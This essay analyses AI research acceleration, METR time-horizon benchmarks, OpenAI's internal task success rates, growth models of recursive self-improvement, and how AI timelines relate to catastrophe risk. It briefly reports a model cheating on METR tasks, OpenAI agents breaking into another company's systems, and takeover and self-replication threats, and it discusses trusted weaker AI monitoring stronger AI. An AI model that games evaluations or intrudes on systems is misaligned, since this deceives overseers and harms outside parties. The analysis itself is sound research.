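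Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies a large gain. He calculates that if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree.

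Suppose, for illustration (the numbers aren't Kwa's), that coding and everything else contribute equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If the agents use twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the useful code has only quadrupled and output has doubled. It is hard to know how wordy the agents are without reading their code.

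### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic's statements about itself were more cautious than its employees' survey answers. In February 2026 it argued that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed but thought the evidence was inadequate, because the staff survey was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

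Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 for the speedup factor. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the factor might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

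Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration, so it matters whether the company has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have passed the point its policy describes as "dramatic acceleration".

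Anthropic's own published estimate was at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and had risen to 1.7 by November. McCandlish said on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

Anthropic and METR mostly agree about the size of the acceleration, but both used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds.

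### When a speed-up feeds itself

Economists have started to examine recursive self-improvement, for example in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026). A simple model adapted from growth economics shows why AI development can speed up without continuing to accelerate.

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a company gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling research effort raises the growth rate of A by a factor of 2^λ, where λ, the return to added effort, is less than 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, because ideas get harder to find as the easy improvements run out.

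If AI does the research, better software amounts to more or better researchers, so effort grows in step with A. The two effects then combine:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each software improvement more than makes up for the added difficulty of the next, and growth speeds up on its own. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
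|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | 2 | 0.5 |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months | 45 months | 84 months |

In the left-hand column, the loop sustains itself, and growth would eventually become infinitely fast if nothing else intervened. But software has to improve a thousandfold to double the growth rate. In the right-hand column, the loop fades. After one or two doublings, it would be hard to tell the two cases apart using ordinary benchmarks.

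Anthropic's pace doubled much faster than the left-hand column implies. The natural explanation in this model is that research effort jumped as staff began using AI for more of their work. With λ at 0.6, the pace doubles when effort rises 3.2-fold. If effort then stayed at the new level while ideas kept getting harder to find, two more doublings of software would return the pace to its original level. A one-time gain from adopting better tools can look for several months just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

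The same formula also casts doubt on the Slack polls. If effort had risen 12-fold, progress would be about 4.4 times as fast, well above even the threefold speedup that METR considered possible.

### The limit set by chips

So far the model leaves out computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. If research labour and experiment compute contribute equally to effort, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software multiplies total effort by only √2. Even with λ at 0.6, the exponent becomes 0.3 − 0.5, or −0.2, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, whereas with unlimited chips the loop would sustain itself.

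Companies keep buying chips, which can make a weak feedback loop look strong. With the same numbers and a fixed human staff, software growth eventually settles at 0.6 times the growth rate of experiment compute. If AI does the researchers' work instead, it settles at 1.5 times. Automation therefore makes long-run software progress 2.5 times as fast without causing an explosion, and progress would slow again if the supply of chips stopped growing. So a lasting doubling of the pace wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

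The limit is tighter if researchers cannot make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking more carefully about the ones they run. If they spend half of a project's time waiting for results, even instantaneous coding can at most double its speed.

METR looked for limits on algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months and saw no evidence of any. It concluded that there is a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the current one. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR considered the right bottlenecks.

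### How strong the loop is now

Ramez Naam, who also criticized METR's time horizons, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is to produce an intelligence explosion. In the model, one fairly natural measure of the loop's strength is k, the number of times research effort doubles for each doubling of software. It is below 1 while people still do part of the research and reaches 1 with full automation. If we ignore chips, the loop sustains itself when k is greater than β/λ, which is 0.83 in the left-hand column of the table.

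METR's figures allow a rough guess at k. Alexander cites an estimate that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms. If the other half came from compute and did not speed up, the pace of software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double. Without AI's contribution, software would be improving at 1.4 times its old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by 3/1.4, or about 2.1. With λ at 0.6, that requires 3.6 times as much effort, which is 1.8 doublings. If software used to double every eight months, then at three times that pace it doubled 4.5 times in the past year. Dividing 1.8 by 4.5 gives a k of 0.4, so the loop would have to be about twice as strong to sustain itself.

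Less favourable assumptions produce a figure like Naam's. If the total acceleration is 1.4, as it was when METR included all developers, and AI accounts for only half of it, k falls to about 0.22. If ideas also get harder to find twice as fast, with β at 1, the loop needs a k of 1.67 to sustain itself, which is more than seven times as high. Even full automation would not be enough, because it would raise k only to 1. Naam may have calculated his figure quite differently, but people who accept the same report can easily disagree about how strong the loop is.

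The best reply to Naam is that the loop's present strength is a poor guide to its later strength. The loop is weak partly because people still do much of the work, and k should rise as AI takes over more of it. If METR's interviewees are right that AI will soon contribute more autonomously, k could rise quickly. This reply works only if λ is larger than β and chips don't limit progress. The fastest forecasts assume both conditions, but titotal doubts them, and we can't tell from METR's estimate of the current speed-up whether either holds.

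A more useful measurement would be how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes at a fixed amount of computing power, reported with figures for staff and experiment compute over the same period. If doubling times keep getting shorter while staff and chips grow no faster than before, that is good evidence that the loop is sustaining itself. If doubling times shorten once and then lengthen, AI has probably provided a one-time gain. AECI is poorly suited to this because it mixes software improvements with the effects of larger training runs.

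METR has seen some of the necessary data, including Anthropic's historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Even with those estimates, we might need a few more doublings to tell whether progress is speeding up. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the sixth doubling takes about 30% less time than the first, a difference that might be barely visible in noisy data.

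A company could estimate part of the answer sooner by giving some of its research teams much more AI help than others, keeping their staff and chips equal, and comparing how much each team improves the same training process. If a fourfold increase in AI labour hardly helped, λ would be low and the case for an explosion would be much weaker. A large improvement would show that λ is high, but researchers would still have to find out how quickly ideas run out.

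## Whether test scores predict performance on real research

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled applies to well-specified tasks. Research is often vaguer. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how often AI completes the work their own researchers give it. METR's tests suggest that the best models can handle tasks of several hours at an 80% success rate, while the company figures suggest tasks of only a few minutes at the same rate. A forecaster who relies on the tests will think AI is much closer to automating research than one who relies on the company figures.

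### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

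p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller b puts the two further apart.

A 50% horizon of two hours means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore raise its success rate only to about two-thirds, and only if somebody could tell which attempts had worked.

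### Where the scale runs out

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January revision, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, half METR's original estimate of seven months.

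METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs many tasks the model can do and many it can't. In January METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five take 16 hours or longer. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

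With so few long tasks, the way cheating is scored can also change the estimate a lot. In June METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it falls among shorter tasks, which are more plentiful. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 jumped above the trend on the 50% chart but stayed close to it on the 80% chart, so some of the apparent jump was probably noise.

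On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the chart, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (presumably at 50% success), and that horizons double every 3.6 months. So the exponential trend has continued beyond the old limit. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and people are often wrong about how long a project will take.

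METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR might use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are getting better at them.

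Progress may well be slower on work that a computer can't check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking lets companies train models on huge numbers of problems without paying people to grade each attempt. Nobody can grade a research direction as cheaply, and it may take months to turn out well or badly.

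### What OpenAI and Google counted

OpenAI's figures come from tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents during their work. The first set, published in September, covers January to July. Success rates generally rose over those months, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

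In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave new figures, with a revised method, for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These times are estimates of how long a person would take, whereas for its older suite METR mostly timed people doing the tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also lists success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

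OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they delegated only monitoring and code for running models, and monitoring rose from a quarter to half of those tasks, average success would rise from about 39% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers have also been giving agents more complex work. If tasks of the same estimated length are getting harder too, the agents have improved more than the table shows.

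Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers only one period, so it provides a second estimate of the level but doesn't show a trend.

### Naam's comparison

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these figures to argue that AI's real abilities are far below what the benchmarks suggest. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He then estimates what METR's tests would show, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This gives roughly six hours for Google, 41 times his first figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his first figure.

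The benchmark side of this comparison looks fair. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, and its 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about eight hours, close to Naam's figure of nine.

The figures for real work are harder to interpret, partly because METR's contractors start with little knowledge of the project, while a researcher at OpenAI may know the code well. An expert might be up to ten times faster, so an OpenAI researcher might finish in an hour what METR counts as a ten-hour task. Naam accepts this but points out that the gaps he found are much larger than tenfold. Still, if the full factor of ten applied, they would shrink to about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google, and most of each original gap would come from differences in who was timed.

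Impossible tasks also have a surprisingly large effect on the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. If three and six hours are roughly the typical task lengths, a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes. This matches Naam's number partly by luck, since his includes an adjustment. If one task in ten is impossible as the researcher wrote it, an agent that does 80% of the possible tasks succeeds at only 72% overall, and the same curve reaches 72% at about 32 minutes. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would never get above 80%. Naam says the uncertainty about such tasks doesn't change his conclusions much. This seems right about whether a gap exists, but not about its exact size.

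We also don't know how often people would succeed at the same work. METR times only the contractors who finish a task, and OpenAI's success rates have no human baseline. If researchers abandon three in ten of their own half-day tasks because the idea turns out to be bad, it is unfair to expect agents to succeed 80% of the time.

Some of the gap is probably real, though. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. Among other things, he objects that METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes, and that its human sample is small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole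 of the work and not just whether it passes an automatic test.

### Whether the gap is growing

If real and benchmark horizons both double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months, because 33 is roughly five doublings. A forecaster could accept all of Naam's figures and move a 2027 date to 2029. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which is a stronger objection because the delay would keep getting longer. He finds that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

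OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. The same kind of curve, fitted separately to the two March figures and the two October ones, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So the same data show fairly fast progress at 50% and very slow progress at 80%. The curve became flatter, with b falling from about 1.0 to 0.66, because agents got much better at long tasks while the fitted success rate on short ones hardly changed. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% horizon lies well outside their range, so the 19-month figure in particular could be badly wrong. But the progress on long tasks doesn't depend on the curve. In October agents succeeded more often at tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March at tasks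 half as long.

Benchmark scores have meanwhile kept rising at the same pace. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. Five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's tests, so these rates imply a doubling every 3.7 months by OpenAI's figure or 4.3 months by Epoch's. If the 19-month figure is even roughly right, the gap at 80% is widening. At 50% it is widening much more slowly, if at all.

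The success rate agents need depends on how people use them. When a researcher can quickly see that an attempt has failed, a 50% success rate may save a lot of time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, so failures take more of the researcher's time. An AI working without supervision needs to be much more reliable, or at least able to fix its own errors before they accumulate.

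### Extrapolating to the end of 2027

The table below is arithmetic, not anybody's forecast. It extends several starting points to December 2027 at a steady rate.

| Starting point | Assumed doubling time | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 80%: 3.1 hours in March 2026 | 4 months | 118 hours, or about three working weeks |
| OpenAI's real tasks, 80%: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 4 months | 3 hours |
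| OpenAI's real tasks, 80%: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 19 months | 27 minutes |
| OpenAI's real tasks, 50%: 2.2 hours in October 2026 | 5 months | 15 hours, or about two working days |

With a doubling time of 4 months, the first row covers 21 months, or 5.25 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 38. The second covers 14 months, or 3.5 doublings, which multiply it by 11. Using the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's latest update raises the first result to about 177 hours and the second to about 4 hours.

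None of these rows accounts for a slowdown, or for the faster growth that most forecasters who expect an SAR in 2027 assume.

### How long the tasks would have to be

Forecasters disagree widely about how long a task AI must handle before it could automate AI research, or the coding part of it. The last column extends the 3.1-hour horizon at the same four-month rate.

| Forecaster | 80% horizon required | Working hours | Date reached |
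|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic in 2025, for a superhuman coder | 1.5 months | 250 | April 2028 |
| Kokotajlo in April 2026, for an automated coder | 1 year | 2,000 | April 2029 |
| Lifland in 2025, for a superhuman coder | 10 years | 20,000 | Mid-2030 |

So even if METR's tests are a good guide to real work, steady growth doesn't reach any of these requirements by the end of 2027. Someone who expects automated coding by then has to assume faster growth, set a lower requirement, or use a method that doesn't depend on horizons, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors now mostly do.

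The requirements are long partly because engineers work on projects that take months, and an AI that could finish only the small pieces would still need people to plan the project and put the pieces together. The requirements may also allow for the gap Naam describes between benchmark times and real ones. He credits *AI 2027* with recognizing that this gap could be large. If Kokotajlo's requirement of one year on METR's tests already includes a 33-fold allowance, it corresponds to about 61 hours of real work. A critic who insists on a full year of real work is then asking for much more than Kokotajlo did. If the length of real work AI can do doubles every four months from 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach 61 hours in mid-2029 and a full year in early 2031.

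AI may also speed up research considerably before it can complete long projects alone. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a six-month horizon would probably be enough to double a company's research speed. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company was already progressing twice as fast overall when the best models' horizons were around a week. People can break a project into week-long pieces and check each one. Long horizons therefore seem less important for speeding up research than the post assumed, though they may still be necessary for doing research without people.

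Critics of the tests often think length is the wrong thing to measure. METR once scored tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that tasks in two of METR's main benchmarks averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On this view, an AI with a one-year horizon on tidy tasks might still be unable to run a month-long research project, which requires deciding what is worth doing and recognizing when an approach is no longer promising. METR found fairly consistent trends across the levels of messiness it tested, but it had no tasks as messy as a research paper.

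In an experiment closer to real research, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers have competed publicly since 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing and running costs. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimated, very roughly, that people need 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1%. By that estimate, the best model's gain might have taken a person 24 hours and cost about $3,750. Twenty-four hours of useful research is far more than Naam's 16 minutes would suggest, but this task had a clear score and allowed many attempts. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable, but many weren't very original.

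OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's initial training and said AI helped carry them out, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

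## Whether a short timeline implies a high risk

Knowing when a forecaster expects superintelligence doesn't tell us how dangerous the forecaster thinks it would be. Getting from a date to a danger means multiplying two probabilities:

risk by a date = chance of ASI by that date × chance of catastrophe if ASI arrives

The second factor is the conditional risk. METR's charts and OpenAI's success rates are almost entirely evidence about the first factor. The formula simplifies by leaving out harm from weaker AI, such as a pandemic that terrorists design with its help, and by dating a catastrophe to ASI's arrival, even if the harm comes years later.

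Ana and Ben are invented forecasters who disagree about both factors.

| | Chance of ASI | Conditional risk | Risk by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, by 2027 | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Ben, by 2027 | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Ana, by 2060 | 95% | 5% | About 5% |
| Ben, by 2060 | 80% | 60% | 48% |

Ana thinks ASI by 2027 is eight times as likely as Ben does, but she gives a lower chance of catastrophe by then. Anyone who asked them only about the risk of catastrophe by 2027 would conclude that they roughly agree. They give nearly the same chance that ASI will arrive by 2060, but Ben's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by then is ten times hers.

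If Ben accepted Ana's dates and kept his own conditional risk, his risk estimate for 2027 would rise from 3% to 24%, but his estimate for 2060 would rise only from 48% to 57%. If he accepted her conditional risk and kept his own dates, his estimate for 2060 would fall to 4%. Changing the dates therefore greatly affects how much danger Ben sees in the next year, but has relatively little effect on how much he sees over the next few decades.

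Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe within five years at 30% must put both the probability of ASI in that time and the risk of catastrophe if ASI arrives at 30% or more, because the product of two probabilities can't be larger than either one. We can infer much less from a low figure for the near future, because it is consistent with both Ana's views and Ben's.

Conditional risk is also an unusual kind of probability, because there are no past superintelligences to count. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a die. Suppose we know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. We could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident we are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. Ana's 5% might be like the first answer, covering only the dangers for which she knows a mechanism,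 while Ben's 60% might include everything he can't rule out. If so, they disagree less about AI than about how to account for what they don't know, and both should probably give a range.

### An experiment with 22 forecasters

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. These dates are fairly close, but the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's attempt in spring 2023 to find out why such people disagree.

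The project was an adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarize each other's views and think of evidence that would change their minds.

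The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

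Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Differing expectations about the near future don't explain much of it either. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions that might divide the two groups and would have answers by 2030. The best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point.

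That figure is small partly because a positive finding would widen the gap. In the example pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the worried participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities by the end of 2030, the sceptic's estimate would barely change and the worried participant's would rise to 30.5%. If it didn't, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Most of the expected convergence came from the possibility that METR wouldn't find the abilities.

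No question covered whether superintelligence would exist by 2030, which might have divided the groups more usefully. The closest question was whether the computing power needed for leading performance in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups tended to treat that as a sign of AI improving itself, but for a typical pair the answer would close only about 1% of the disagreement. The worried group gave it a 16.5% chance of happening by 2030, and if it didn't happen, its median risk estimate would fall from 25% to 23%. On this evidence, even dramatic news about the speed of AI progress may leave most of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

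The study is small, and its organizers chose participants because they disagreed. It also dates from 2023, before most of the progress that now makes 2027 plausible, so the participants might answer differently today.

A large gap in risk doesn't have to mean a large gap in policy. Many of the sceptics found their own low numbers worrying. One of them thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. (The group medians for that outcome by 2100 were in fact 1% and 32%.)

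### The four combinations

Dean Ball's view is fairly close to Ana's. Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80% likely. He expects general superintelligence in five to ten years, or a little longer, which is later than 2027 but much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects. He nonetheless said that the risk of a model going rogue and deciding to harm humans "seems low to me".

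His main reason is that an AI that wanted power would do better to create economic value than to fight. He argues that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are companies, and that intelligent people tend to look for arrangements from which everyone gains. He doesn't assume that anyone will solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. But companies trade with people because they need people's money, labour or permission, and a superintelligence that could supply its own labour might not need any of these. The comparison with companies is also less reassuring because one of them, the East India Company, conquered much of India with its own army.

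Ball also doubts that intelligence alone can achieve everything. A superintelligence would need access to the physical world, and replacing the world's equipment takes a long time. He thinks it could take the American military 15 to 20 years to connect its hardware through common software, and some of its nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball's essay on why he is not a "doomer" (Hyperdimensional's *2023*), objects that AI only has to be better than people, not omnipotent, to wipe them out. The objection seems right, though slow physical change could still give people more time to react.

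Ball's low figure covers only one kind of disaster. He also worries about a future in which AI does nearly all cognitive work, a few people live off the bottlenecks they own, and everyone else has little left to do. He compares this to the invention of farming, which, on a disputed reading of the evidence, left people shorter and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. He may not belong with Ana if "catastrophe" includes a future like that.

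Some people expect both a short timeline and a high risk. Jacob Coxon's warning that humanity might not exist in five years is an example, because AI makes that a serious possibility only if both factors are large. Lifland, his co-authors and Christiano also have short timelines. Their calls for a pause suggest alarm but don't show how high they think the conditional risk is, since someone who shared Ana's 5% estimate could want a pause too.

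Others expect neither an early arrival nor a disaster. Marcus and LeCun both doubt the early dates. Marcus also rejected Coxon's warning, and LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting slow progress towards AGI, "on the timescale of decades". They set a high bar for AGI, defining it as one general system that can automate most economically valuable tasks. Their long timeline alone doesn't show how they view the risk, since Ben's timeline is long too.

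Ben's combination of a long timeline and a high risk is harder to find in print. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study come close to it. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said his view of existential risk "would be substantially different" for the 22nd to 24th centuries. He expected superintelligence to take longer to build than the worried group did, and thought it would then take time to become misaligned and a long time to try to kill everyone.

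Ben's position is consistent, because a common argument for a high conditional risk doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. The worried group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. If that comparison holds for AI, it holds whether the AI arrives in 2027 or 2060. MIRI's expectation that superintelligence would be catastrophic is also a claim about conditional risk, and people can accept it whatever arrival date they expect.

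### Why an early arrival might be more dangerous

Ana and Ben each use a single conditional risk for all dates. This is probably wrong, because a world that builds superintelligence in 2027 would be less prepared than one that builds it in 2045. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and concludes that the risk of AI taking over is probably lower for the later dates.

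A short timeline could raise the risk partly by leaving less time to prepare. If superintelligence arrived in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the rapidly growing field of AI safety would have another eight or 18 years to work, and related fields such as cybersecurity would also advance. Governments would have had time to get used to earlier systems. Forethought expects that if superintelligence arrived in 2027, there would be no binding international agreement on it and governments would be making little use of AI.

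Forethought also expects a faster takeoff if AI research is automated early. AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software is the quickest of these routes and probably the first that AI will automate. If improvements are hard to find, automating AI research takes longer and the takeoff that follows is slower, so early automation suggests that improvements are easy to find.

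The speed of AI progress matters because the most promising defences use weaker AI, which people trust, to restrain stronger AI. The weaker system can help train the stronger one, monitor its behaviour, and protect important computers from attack. Developers can keep replacing the trusted system with a better one if capabilities grow steadily over several years. But if capabilities grow a lot in a few months, the trusted system may be too far behind to be useful, and people will have less time to correct a mistake.

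A fast takeoff would also weaken the case for waiting for evidence of harm. When California was considering an AI safety bill, Ball wrote that he had "never heard a persuasive argument" that waiting for such evidence would mean acting too late. Scott Alexander defended the bill by comparing it to nuclear safety, which nobody would postpone until the first meltdown. As Second Thoughts points out, Ball's position assumes that clear signs of danger will appear well before a catastrophe is possible. That assumption is much more plausible if takeoff lasts ten years than if it lasts ten weeks.

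The best reason to think an early arrival might be safer is that superintelligence would then probably be built from today's kind of AI. Developers first train current models on human writing, which gives the models a detailed understanding of human values, and Forethought thinks this makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. A system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games might be much harder to teach. If superintelligence takes until 2045, developers may have moved on to a less safe method. But understanding human values doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 had presumably been trained on a great deal of writing about why such break-ins are wrong.

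*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a different argument for an early arrival. A slow takeoff would be even safer if it came later, but it may be easier to arrange now, while only a handful of companies are at the frontier, because more could join them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amodei and Altman publicly agreed on pacing development, which would have been harder for the heads of 50 companies, but their agreement hadn't led to a long pause by early December.

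Other dangers do not fall steadily as the date gets later. Two Forethought contributors estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people would control nearly all the world's resources within about a century, assuming AI itself does not take over. One put it at 24% if AI research is automated by 2027, 20% if by 2035 and 25% if by 2045. The other gave roughly 20%, 14% and 20%. They think an early date raises the chance of a coup in the United States because takeoff is faster, while a late date makes it more likely that China leads, and that power would be more likely to end up in a few hands there. They call these rough guesses and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. A later date also leaves more years in which war or an engineered pandemic could occur before superintelligence can help prevent it.

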